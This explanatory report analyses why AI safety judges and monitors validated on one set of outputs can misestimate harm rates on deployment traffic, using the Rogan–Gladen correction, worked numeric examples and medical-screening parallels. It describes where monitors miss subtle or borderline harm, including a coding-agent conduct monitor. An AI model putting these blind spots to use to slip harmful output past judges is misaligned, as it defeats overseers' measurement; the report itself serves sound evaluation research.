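# Spectrum effects: why an AI judge's validated accuracy may not hold on deployment traffic

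## How a judge's measured accuracy is used to estimate a harm rate

The spectrum effect is a change in a test's accuracy that occurs when the cases change but the test stays the same. Medical researchers have long known it from diagnostic tests, and it now applies to AI judges too. An AI judge is a language model or smaller classifier that labels another model's output harmful or harmless. Developers use judges because their models produce far more text than people can read. They measure a judge's accuracy on a limited set of outputs that people have also labelled, then use that accuracy and the judge's verdicts on real traffic to estimate how much harm the traffic contains. If the cases in the traffic differ from those in the labelled set, the judge's accuracy may differ too, which would make the estimate wrong.

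A developer wants to know what share of last month's one million conversations were harmful. Its staff can label about 3,000 of them, and an AI judge can label them all. The 3,000 conversations with human labels are the validation set, which some papers call a calibration set or golden set, and the full million are the deployment traffic. The harm rate, which epidemiologists would call the prevalence, is the true share of harmful conversations in the traffic. The flag rate is the share that the judge labels harmful, rightly or wrongly. The developer can observe the flag rate and wants to use it to estimate the harm rate.

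For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of its users' recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns "would be marked as potentially violating our harassment policy". This is a flag rate, and how far it is from the harm rate depends on the labeller's errors. OpenAI describes the pipeline as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. Reading a sample by hand would hardly help at this level, because a random 3,000 turns would contain one or two marked ones.

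### The two-by-two table

Suppose the developer adds extra harmful conversations to its validation set because a random sample would contain few. People label 600 of the set's 3,000 conversations harmful and the other 2,400 harmless, and the judge then labels the same conversations. These counts are invented.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 540 | 48 | 588 |
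| Judge passes | 60 | 2,352 | 2,412 |
| Total | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

Each column gives one accuracy figure. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, here 540 of 600, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 2,352 of 2,400, or 0.98. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 2%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0.88. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of zero flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flags carry no information about harm.

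Real judges can do much worse than this invented one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared judges at Meta on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violated a safety policy. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the other 917, for a sensitivity of 0.76, a specificity of 0.85 and a J of 0.61. Two thirds of its flags were false alarms, largely because harmless outputs outnumbered harmful ones by eleven to one.

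The table treats the human label as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do the same in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming that human labellers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. People do disagree about what is harmful, and a wrong human label distorts every figure above. This report still treats human labels as correct from here on, because labelling errors would otherwise be hard to tell apart from the spectrum effect.

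"Positive" always means harmful here, but some papers use it differently. Lee and colleagues use it for a correct answer, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use it in their main example for the response that a human prefers. Reversing the label swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged. For example, Lee and colleagues simulate a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If the incorrect answers were the harmful outputs, that judge would have sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 in the terms used here.

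### From the flag rate to the harm rate

Write *h* for the harm rate and *f* for the flag rate. Flags on the deployment traffic come from two sources. Harmful conversations make up a share *h* of the traffic, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − *h*, and the judge flags a fraction of those equal to its false-positive rate. Adding the two gives

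$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times h + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - h)$$

Collecting the terms in *h* turns this into a straight line:

$$f = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J \times h$$

The line starts at the false-positive rate, which is what the judge would flag in traffic with no harm in it at all, and it rises by J for each unit of harm. Solving for *h*:

$$h = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{f - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

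So the developer subtracts the flags that wholly harmless traffic would produce and divides the remainder by J. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced it for medical screening and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Work on AI judges uses the same correction unchanged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the second form above to estimate a model's failure rate, on the condition that the judge beats random guessing. Without such a condition, J could be zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

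Suppose the true harm rate in the million conversations is 1%, which the developer does not know, and the judge performs as it did on the validation set. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations and 19,800 (2%) of the 990,000 harmless ones. That makes 28,800 flags, a flag rate of 2.88%, which is nearly three times the true rate. The correction gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, the true rate.

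The validation set was 20% harmful and the traffic 1% harmful, but this difference did not bias the estimate, because each accuracy figure is calculated from only the harmful or only the benign conversations. The share of flags that are correct and the share of passed conversations that are harmful do depend on the harm rate. On the validation set, 540 of 588 flags were correct (92%), and 60 of 2,412 passed conversations were harmful (2.5%). Applying those percentages to the traffic's flagged and passed conversations gives a harm rate of 5.1%, about five times the true rate. In the traffic, only 9,000 of 28,800 flags (31%) are correct. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of mismatch, holding the true rate in the test data at 50% while varying the rate in the labelled data between 25% and 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

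The correction makes the estimate less precise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a case from an East African health survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had compared the test with a laboratory assay in 221 pregnant people with HIV and 32 without, and estimated its sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error is this large mainly because the specificity estimate comes from only 32 people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the false-positive rate would have been 6.25%, higher than the share that tested positive in the survey, and the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

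With the developer's 2,400 harmless conversations, the false-positive rate is known much more precisely than that, but the 1% estimate still has a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points. If staff had instead labelled 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the traffic and counted the harmful ones, the standard error would have been about 0.18 points. So for one overall figure in one month, labelling a random sample gives a more precise estimate than using the judge. Lee and colleagues tested judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, and none gave a lower variance than human labelling alone with the same number of human labels. They expect stronger judges to do better, and on an easier benchmark one judge already gave a lower variance.

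Once the table exists, the developer can reuse it for next month's traffic, for the next model or for each topic separately, without paying for more human labels.

### The transport assumption

Reuse has a condition. The correction combines a flag rate from the deployment traffic with a sensitivity and a specificity from the validation set, and the result is right only if the judge has the same error rates in both places:

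$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful}) = P_{\text{validation}}(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful})$$

$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}) = P_{\text{validation}}(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless})$$

Edwards and colleagues state this transport assumption as a requirement that the estimates be "transportable to the main study", and they suspect that a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is the largest barrier to using the formula. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes the same point about judges. A developer may reuse a measured accuracy in a new context only if it is effectively the same in both contexts.

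Studies often state the assumption that a judge's accuracy rates stay constant but don't test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs, and it lists among its limitations the assumption that both rates are constant across all of them. The 164 pairs are weak evidence about the 65,704 unless they are a representative sample of them.

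If the developer draws its validation set at random from the traffic it wants to measure, the judge's error rates on the two match, apart from sampling noise. Chen and colleagues show that in this situation another method, prediction-powered inference, has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In its simplest form, it takes the flag rate and subtracts the average excess of judge labels over human labels. But at a 1% harm rate, a random sample of 3,000 conversations includes only about 30 harmful ones, which is a small number for measuring sensitivity. By next month, the sample is also no longer a random draw from the current traffic.

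If the judge's error rates on deployment traffic differ from those measured in validation, the formula usually still produces a plausible harm rate. The result signals a problem only when it is impossible. For example, if the developer's judge flagged 1.5% of the traffic, less than its supposed false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected harm rate would be −0.6%. Edwards and colleagues note that such a conflict may mean that the validation data do not apply to the population being measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, which hides this warning. Chance can also produce a small negative value, as it nearly did in the HIV example.

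Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. But the judge's share of errors also depends on what it reads, and the validation set and the traffic can differ in their harm rate, in the definition of harm behind the labels, and in their case mix.

A difference in the harm rate alone does not cause a problem, as the worked example showed. Collot and colleagues make a slightly broader claim, that sensitivity and specificity "remain stable across datasets with different class ratios". This is true when only the ratio changes, for instance when someone drops half of the harmless examples at random. But two datasets with different harm rates usually also come from different sources, and then sensitivity and specificity may differ too.

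If harm is defined differently for the two datasets, they measure different quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content, so the same reply may be a violation in a teenager's conversation and acceptable in an adult's. A validation set labelled under the adult rules cannot give a judge's accuracy under the stricter ones. Adjusting the formula does not fix this, so people have to relabel the set under the stricter rules.

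The remaining factor is the case mix, meaning the make-up of the harmful and the harmless outputs by severity, topic, style or source. It can change while the harm rate and the definition stay fixed, and such a change produces a spectrum effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that response length, style or prompt type might shift a judge's error rates between datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports a direct measurement. The company uses a monitor to grade its coding agents' conduct by severity from 0 to 4, and it compared the monitor's grades with human ones. On 21 transcripts that people had graded level 3, the monitor assigned level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 that people considered borderline level 3, it did so 69% of the time. These samples are small, and some of the gap may reflect doubt about where level 3 begins, since the monitor put 98.2% of the borderline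 transcripts at level 2 or above. But the monitor and its threshold were the same for both groups. A developer who validated the monitor on the first group and then met the second in its traffic would use a sensitivity of 0.98 in the formula when the correct value was 0.69.

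## Why error rates change when the mix of cases changes

OpenAI's monitor did far better on clear level-3 transcripts than on borderline ones. Its sensitivity was about 76% across all 84 transcripts, 63 of which were borderline, but the same monitor's sensitivity would be 83% with equal numbers of each. Sensitivity is an average over the harmful cases collected for the test, so it changes with the mix of cases.

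### Sensitivity and specificity as weighted averages

Sort the harmful outputs into kinds. Let *w* be the share of harmful outputs that belong to a given kind *k*, and *s* the share of that kind that the judge flags. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Specificity is a similar sum over the kinds of harmless output, with the judge's pass rate on each kind in place of *s*. These identities follow from the rules of probability alone, so they hold for any judge.

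A hypothetical judge with overall accuracy close to that of the developer's judge flags 98% of overt harm, such as full instructions for something the policy forbids. It flags 70% of partial or hedged harm, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the steps. It flags only 40% of subtle harm, such as one dangerous suggestion inside otherwise sensible medical advice. Overt harm makes up most of the harmful cases in the developer's validation set but not in its deployment traffic.

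| Kind of harmful output | Sensitivity | Share of harmful cases, validation | Share of harmful cases, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.98 | 80% | 30% |
| Partial or hedged | 0.70 | 15% | 40% |
| Subtle | 0.40 | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **0.909** | **0.694** |

The two totals are

$$0.80 \times 0.98 + 0.15 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.909$$

$$0.30 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.694$$

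The judge misses 9% of harmful outputs in validation and 31% in deployment, although its weights, its prompt and the definition of harm have not changed.

For harmless cases, suppose the judge passes 99.9% of ordinary chat and 95% of harmless talk about sensitive topics, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. A validation set split evenly between the two gives a specificity of 0.9745. Traffic that is 98% ordinary chat gives 0.998, and traffic that is 90% ordinary chat gives 0.994. These specificities differ by less than 0.03, but the false-positive rates are 2.55%, 0.2% and 0.6%, so the validation rate is about thirteen times the lowest deployment rate. When harm is rare, this gap can affect the harm estimate more than the fall in sensitivity does.

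A test's sensitivity depends on the group of people tested as well as on the test and the disease. Doctors long treated it as a fixed property of the test and the disease alone, a view that *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) traces to an early article by Ledley and Lusted on probabilistic reasoning in medicine. The paper shows why this view fails with an example that involves no randomness. If 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor, a perfect test for the antibody has a sensitivity of 80% for the disease, because it is always positive for those people and always negative for the other 20%. In juvenile arthritis the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test has a higher sensitivity in older patients. An AI judge's sensitivity likewise has a definite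 value only for a specified population of outputs.

How far the average moves depends on which kinds gain weight. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) puts this as a covariance. For each kind, let *r* be its share of harmful cases in deployment divided by its share in validation. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{deployment}} - \text{sensitivity}_{\text{validation}} = \operatorname{Cov}(r, s)$$

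where the covariance is taken over the harmful validation cases. In the example *r* is 0.375 for overt harm, 2.67 for partial harm and 6 for subtle harm. The kinds that grow are the ones the judge handles badly, and the covariance is −0.215, which is the drop from 0.909 to 0.694. If the traffic had become more overt than the validation set, the covariance would be positive and the validation figure too low. The covariance is zero if the judge is equally good on every kind, however far the mix moves. So a judge with a flat sensitivity of 0.70 on everything would be safer to carry over to new traffic than this one, despite its worse validation score.

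The ratio *r* exists only if every kind of case in the traffic also occurs in the validation set. The study of AI peer reviews did not meet this condition. Its labelled pairs came from a set built around AI reviews and included no pair in which humans had written both items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* still applies the error rates to such pairs and calls the transfer "a plausible but untested assumption". If a kind is missing from validation, the judge's sensitivity on it can take any value without changing the validation figure. A kind that is rare in validation is nearly as much of a problem, because its sensitivity is estimated from few cases. If the developer's 600 harmful validation cases include 30 subtle ones, the sensitivity estimate of 0.40 for subtle cases has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and those cases carry 30% of the weight in deployment.

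The calculation also assumes that 0.70 is the right figure for partial harm in both the validation set and the traffic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* states this condition formally. Given a case's features and true label, the chance of each verdict must not depend on which agent produced the case. If partial harm is harder to spot in the traffic than in the validation set, then 0.70 averages easier and harder cases in the wrong proportions, and the developer needs to divide partial harm into finer kinds.

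*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) considers using a judge to measure the change between two versions of an agent that attempt the same tasks. The judge's error rates differ from task to task but are the same for both versions. The judged difference between the versions then equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J on the tasks where the outcomes differ, not by the judge's average J over all tasks. Suppose a new version differs from the old one only in producing more subtle harm. The invented judge has a J of about 0.4 on subtle harm, so it would show about 40% of the increase, although its J on the whole validation set is 0.88.

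### A score, a threshold and a severity distribution that moves

Separate kinds are a convenience, since much harm is a matter of degree. The continuous version of the argument needs a severity *x* for each output, a line *c* above which people call the output harmful, and a judge that forms an imprecise score for *x* and flags the output when the score passes a threshold. If *g(x)* is the distribution of severity among the harmful outputs, then

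$$\text{sensitivity} = \int_{c}^{\infty} P(\text{flag} \mid x)\, g(x)\, dx$$

The judge fixes the first factor in the integral and the population fixes the second.

Suppose the judge's scoring error follows a bell curve and its threshold is set at the human line. If severity is measured in units of the judge's typical error, the judge flags half of the outputs exactly on the line, 84% of those one unit above it and 98% of those two units above it. If severity among harmful outputs tails off exponentially above the line, sensitivity is 0.91 when they average four units above it and 0.76 when they average one. Harmless outputs with the same shape of tail below the line produce a false-positive rate of 1% when they average 40 units below it and 8.6% when they average four.

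A developer who lowers the judge's threshold knows that this raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. A shift in the severity distribution can also change the error rates, but nothing in the judge's configuration changes to alert the developer.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated how a medical test's error rates change with the mix of patients. They defined disease as a true value of at least 7 on a trait such as blood glucose, which the test measured with error. In the first scenario the trait followed one bell curve, and they changed the prevalence by shifting the whole curve. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% over the range they covered. In the second scenario the curve had two humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly diseased. At a prevalence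 of 20%, the single curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, compared with 98% and 99% for the two-humped curve. Fewer people in the two-humped population had values near the cut-off, so fewer were at risk of a wrong result.

A different harm rate does no damage by itself, but the first scenario shows that other changes can come with it. If harm is defined by a cutoff on a continuum, whatever raises the harm rate in real traffic will usually also change how many cases lie just above and just below the cutoff. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that error rates are independent of prevalence only when the condition is truly either-or, or the test perfect, and when misclassification is equally likely with and without the disease. They add that these conditions are rarely met.

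Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* that a test detects people whose disease exceeds some level, and that this level stays constant. They object to treating sensitivity as a chance that applies equally to everyone with the disease. In their model, a cheap tongue-swab test that detects only higher bacterial loads would find 33% of tuberculosis in the general population, 55% among people who report a cough when screened and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. Measured accuracy also differs between real settings. In the data that Elie and Coste (2008) analysed in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, one smear test had 70% sensitivity and 94% specificity in routine screening, and 93% sensitivity and 60% specificity in referral clinics.

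The threshold model fits an AI judge less well than it fits a swab test. Severity is only one of the things that make a harmful output easy or hard to catch, and false alarms have causes of their own. In tuberculosis testing, DNA left over from an old infection can turn a molecular test positive in someone who no longer has the disease, so specificity depends on the share of such people among those tested. Similarly, a judge could flag a harmless summary of an extremist pamphlet because it shares vocabulary with harmful outputs, even though its severity is far below the threshold. The discrete version, with kinds of cases chosen to reflect what confuses the judge, is therefore often more useful than the threshold model.

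### What the unbiasedness result of Lee and colleagues covers

The Rogan–Gladen correction does not stay unbiased under every distribution shift. Moving from an 80/15/5 mix to a 30/40/30 mix, for example, lowers the true sensitivity from 0.909 to 0.694, but the formula still uses 0.909. In the abstract of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues write that their framework, which is this correction with a confidence interval, "remains unbiased under distribution shift", but the body of the paper proves a narrower claim.

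They compare five methods of estimating the share of positives and list what each needs to be correct. The table below restates the five methods for harm rates. The last column applies each to the developer's first example, with 20% harm in the validation set and 1% in the traffic.

| Estimator | Calculation | What it assumes | Estimate (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate alone | Share of traffic flagged | The flag rate equals the harm rate | 2.9% |
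| Validation set alone | Share of the validation set that is harmful | Same harm rate in both | 20% |
| Difference estimator (simplest prediction-powered inference) | Flag rate, plus the validation harm rate minus the validation flag rate | Same average gap between human label and verdict | 3.3% |
| Conditional calibration | Flagged and passed shares, each multiplied by its validation chance of harm | Same chance of harm given the verdict | 5.1% |
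| Rogan–Gladen | Flag rate minus false-positive rate, divided by J | Same chance of each verdict given the true label | 1.0% |

For the last row, Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of each verdict given the true label is the same in both datasets, but that the share of positives differs. By Bayes' rule, the chance of harm given the verdict must then differ too, so conditional calibration fails. The validation-only and difference estimators also fail, because each depends on the harm rate in the validation set. Rogan–Gladen uses only the quantity assumed to be the same in both datasets, so it remains valid. The relevant proof in their appendix shows algebraically that inverting the two-by-two table gives the familiar formula, but it doesn't deal with shift.

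The simulation has the same structure. Each of its 10,000 runs generated 1,000 test items and 200 labelled items, gave the judge the same error rates on both sets, and let only the share of positives differ. Each simulated item had a true label but no topic, length or severity, so the mix of cases within the positives or within the negatives could not change. The test on real data could not reveal a case-mix problem either. It split human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena at random, with 10% for calibration and 90% for testing, and repeated this 100 times, so the two parts had the same mix apart from chance.

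So the result is correct for what machine-learning researchers call label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the contents of each class don't. Experimenters can create label shift by accident. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that reweighting a dataset by class always produces it, since reweighting leaves the distribution inside each class alone. A benchmark that varies the harm rate by randomly dropping harmful or harmless examples therefore guarantees label shift, so it can't test whether that assumption holds.

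The ranking would have reversed if they had instead held fixed the probability of harm given the judge's verdict. Suppose that on new traffic 92% of flagged conversations and 2.5% of passed ones are harmful, as in the developer's validation set, and that the judge now flags 10% of conversations. The true harm rate is then 11.4%. Conditional calibration estimates this rate exactly, while Rogan–Gladen gives 9.1%.

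Lee and colleagues go further in an appendix, where they let the judge's behaviour depend on other features as well as the true label, and assume only that it is stable once both are given. They suggest estimating a separate two-by-two table for each group, such as short and long responses, correcting the flag rate within each group, and then combining the groups. This applies the weighted-average identity, and it would fix the kind of failure in the example if the groups were the right ones. They propose it as future work and report no data on it. It also works only for features that a program can identify in unlabelled traffic, such as length and prompt type. It can't group harmful outputs by whether they are overt or subtle, because that requires finding the harmful outputs first.

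### Stable error rates or a stable meaning for each verdict

A developer with labels from one dataset and verdicts from another has to assume that some relationship between verdicts and truth is the same in both. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the chance of each verdict given the truth is the same. The main alternative is to assume that the chance of harm given a flag or a pass is the same. If the judge is imperfect and the harm rate differs between the datasets, the two assumptions cannot both hold.

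Prediction-powered inference belongs with the second option. Chen and colleagues show that the most precise estimator for their set-up uses the expected human label given the judge's label, and that the prediction-powered estimators approximate it. Both assumptions hold in their set-up because people label a random draw of the items. Outside it, the method relies on its own transport assumption. Fiedler notes that a tuned version, PPI++, uses calibration data tied to the particular model whose responses people labelled, whereas Rogan–Gladen calibration describes the judge and can in principle serve for several models, provided the judge's error rates don't change between them.

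*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) considers two changes to an evaluation designed to correct scores on 300 target items using a 288-row audit. A larger audit would narrow the interval but would still need the assumption that links the audit to the target. Prediction-powered inference with the same audit would need that assumption too.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, base the choice on which way causation runs between the text and its true label. If the label comes first and produces the text, it is reasonable to assume stable error rates. Their example is a shopper who decides whether to recommend a product and then writes a review. Similarly, a disease produces its symptoms. If the text comes first and readers then decide on the label, as when other shoppers rate a review as helpful, the argument for stable error rates no longer holds. *Aligning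 Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* makes the same point about weather forecasting, where today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, so it makes no sense to treat the rain as fixed first.

Most harm labels are of the second sort, because a person reads an output and applies a policy to it. Wu and Resnick put the toxicity of social-media comments in this group. This counts against using Rogan–Gladen for AI judges, but it doesn't show that a given score means the same thing in validation and deployment. Two different texts can get the same score from a classifier and still have different chances of being harmful. If one is common in the validation set and the other in the traffic, the chance that a text with that score is harmful changes, even though readers would label each text just as before. Relying on a stable score therefore requires a further assumption that this chance stays the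 same, which doesn't follow from how the labels are produced.

They simulated datasets of 20,000 items to see how choosing the wrong assumption affects the estimates. In half the simulations, error rates were stable between the base and target data. In the other half, the chance of a positive label given the score was stable. They analysed each simulation with both a mixture model and a probabilistic estimator. The mixture model assumes stable error rates, as Rogan–Gladen does, but uses the full range of scores. The probabilistic estimator assumes that the chance of a positive label given the score is stable.

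| What was stable in the simulation | Classifier | True rate in base data | True rate in target data | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming stable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Error rates | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning of the score | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of the score | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

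With the right assumption, even the weak classifier did well. With the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one by 36 and 65. Assuming that a score's meaning is stable dampens any change in the scores, while assuming stable error rates amplifies it. The dampening can set a minimum for the harm estimate. In the developer's validation set, 2.5% of passed conversations were harmful, so conditional calibration can never return less than 2.5%, even if the judge flags nothing. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate will be too high.

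Wu and Resnick found the same problem in real data. They had crowdworkers label roughly 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, posted in August 2021, and then used Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, to estimate the share of toxic comments in every week of 2022. The two assumptions gave estimates that differed by far more than sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X came out as more toxic than Reddit under one assumption and less toxic under the other.

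Stable error rates for an AI judge are most plausible when the validation set and the traffic come from one source and differ only because somebody enriched the set with harmful cases, drawn at random from all the harmful cases in that source. They are also plausible if the only change is that the same sort of misuse becomes more or less frequent. It is safe to assume that each verdict keeps the same chance of harm when staff choose what to label by the verdict. For example, they might label 500 flagged and 500 passed conversations, drawn at random from this month's traffic, to estimate this month's harm rate. Wu and Resnick show that such a sample preserves the chance of harm given the score, because selection depended only on the score. The sample does not preserve sensitivity, which is inflated by the oversampling of flagged cases, so staff who calculated it directly from those 1,000 labels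 would introduce verification bias.

Neither assumption is plausible when the kinds of harmful or harmless conversation change, as they can with a new group of users or a new product feature. In the example with overt, partial and subtle harm, suppose the harm rate is 20% in both validation and deployment, so that only the case mix differs, and 98% of the harmless deployment traffic is ordinary chat. Every quantity that either method would take from the validation set then changes. Sensitivity falls from 0.909 to 0.694, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful rises from 90% to 99%, and the share of passed conversations that are harmful rises from 2.3% to 7.1%.

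Wu and Resnick say the biggest limitation of their work is that they can offer only limited guidance on which assumption to choose, and they add that real datasets may differ in both ways at once. They propose calibrating two independent classifiers on the same labelled data, applying both assumptions with each, and preferring the assumption under which the two classifiers agree about the new data. This check is somewhat useful when the classifiers make unrelated mistakes. But two language models with similar training and the same policy in their prompts may well both miss subtle harm. Their estimates would then fall together as harm became subtler, so they would agree but be too low.

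## How shifted error rates distort the harm estimate

When the case mix differs between validation and deployment, an exact formula gives the error in the corrected harm estimate. The formula shows why a large fall in sensitivity can distort the estimate less than a change in specificity too small to notice.

### The bias formula

Let *s* and *c* be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the validation set, *s′* and *c′* their values on the deployment traffic, and *h*, as before, the true harm rate. *J* = *s* + *c* − 1 uses the validation values because those are the ones the developer has. Suppose for now that the developer has unlimited labels and traffic, so there is no sampling error.

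The flag rate that the developer observes depends on the deployment values:

$$f = s'h + (1 - c')(1 - h)$$

If the judge had kept its validation error rates, the flag rate would have been

$$f_0 = sh + (1 - c)(1 - h)$$

and the correction would have turned it into *h* exactly. The difference between the two is the surplus or shortfall of flags due to the shift:

$$f - f_0 = (s' - s)h + (c - c')(1 - h)$$

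The correction subtracts a constant from the flag rate and divides by J, so this difference reaches the estimate divided by J. Writing *ĥ* for the corrected estimate,

$$\hat{h} - h = \frac{(s' - s)h + (c - c')(1 - h)}{s + c - 1}$$

Fiedler derives an equivalent expression for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and tests it on real data. Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler then used the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to estimate the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B. The estimate was 66.5%, but the true accuracy was 73.8%. The formula predicts an underestimate of 5.4 points, about three quarters of the actual 7.3, and Fiedler attributes the rest to chance in the calibration labels.

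### When harm is rare, specificity matters most

The formula weights the change in sensitivity by *h* and the change in specificity by 1 − *h*. At a harm rate of 0.2%, the second weight is 499 times the first, so the fall in sensitivity from 0.909 to 0.694 in the earlier example moves the estimate only as much as a change of 0.0004 in specificity would. A developer would need tens of thousands of labelled harmless conversations to detect a change that small.

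If only the sensitivity shifts, the estimate is wrong by a fixed proportion, since the formula reduces to *ĥ* = *h* × J′/J, where J′ is the deployment value of J. In the example, that gives about 0.15% when the truth is 0.2%. A shift in specificity instead adds nearly the same number of percentage points whatever the harm rate is, so the error can far exceed a low harm rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which estimates how often police crash reports document pregnancy and fetal harm, points out that when prevalence is near one in a thousand, any specificity short of near perfection gives more false positives than true cases and makes the corrected count meaningless.

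Suppose the true harm rate in the developer's million conversations is now 0.2%, so 2,000 of them are harmful. These have the subtler deployment mix, so the judge catches 69.4% of them, or 1,388. As before, it wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary chat and 5% of harmless conversations about sensitive topics.

In the first scenario, half of the harmless validation cases are on sensitive topics, but only 2% of the harmless traffic is. The validation false-positive rate is 2.55%. The rate in deployment is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%, which makes 1,976 false flags among 998,000 harmless conversations. With the 1,388 correct flags that is 3,364 in all, a flag rate of 0.34%. The correction gives

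$$\hat{h} = \frac{0.00336 - 0.0255}{0.909 + 0.9745 - 1} = -0.025$$

A developer who sets negative results to zero would report no harm at all.

In the second scenario, the harmless validation cases are all ordinary chat, and 10% of the harmless traffic is on sensitive topics. The validation false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the deployment rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. That makes 5,888 false flags and 7,276 flags in all, a flag rate of 0.73%. The correction gives

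$$\hat{h} = \frac{0.00728 - 0.001}{0.909 + 0.999 - 1} = 0.0069$$

or 0.69%, about 3.5 times the truth. The bias formula splits each error into its two parts:

| | Validation half sensitive, traffic 2% | Validation all ordinary, traffic 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Error from the sensitivity shift | −0.05 points | −0.05 points |
| Error from the specificity shift | −2.66 points | +0.54 points |
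| Corrected estimate | −2.51% | 0.69% |

Sensitivity fell by 0.215 in both scenarios, which contributed 0.05 percentage points to the error in the harm estimate. In the second scenario, specificity also fell, by only 0.005, but this contributed about eleven times as much error. The estimated harm rate in that scenario would have been 0.54% even if the traffic had contained no harm.

The first result is negative, so it is visibly wrong. But Lee and colleagues cut off any part of their confidence interval that falls outside 0 to 100%. The whole interval is below zero here, so their procedure would return 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%. A smaller mismatch in the harmless cases can distort the estimate without making it negative. If 4% of the harmless validation cases had been on sensitive topics instead of half, the estimate would have been 0.04%, which looks plausible but is less than a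 quarter of the true value. An estimate of 0.69% would not look odd either.

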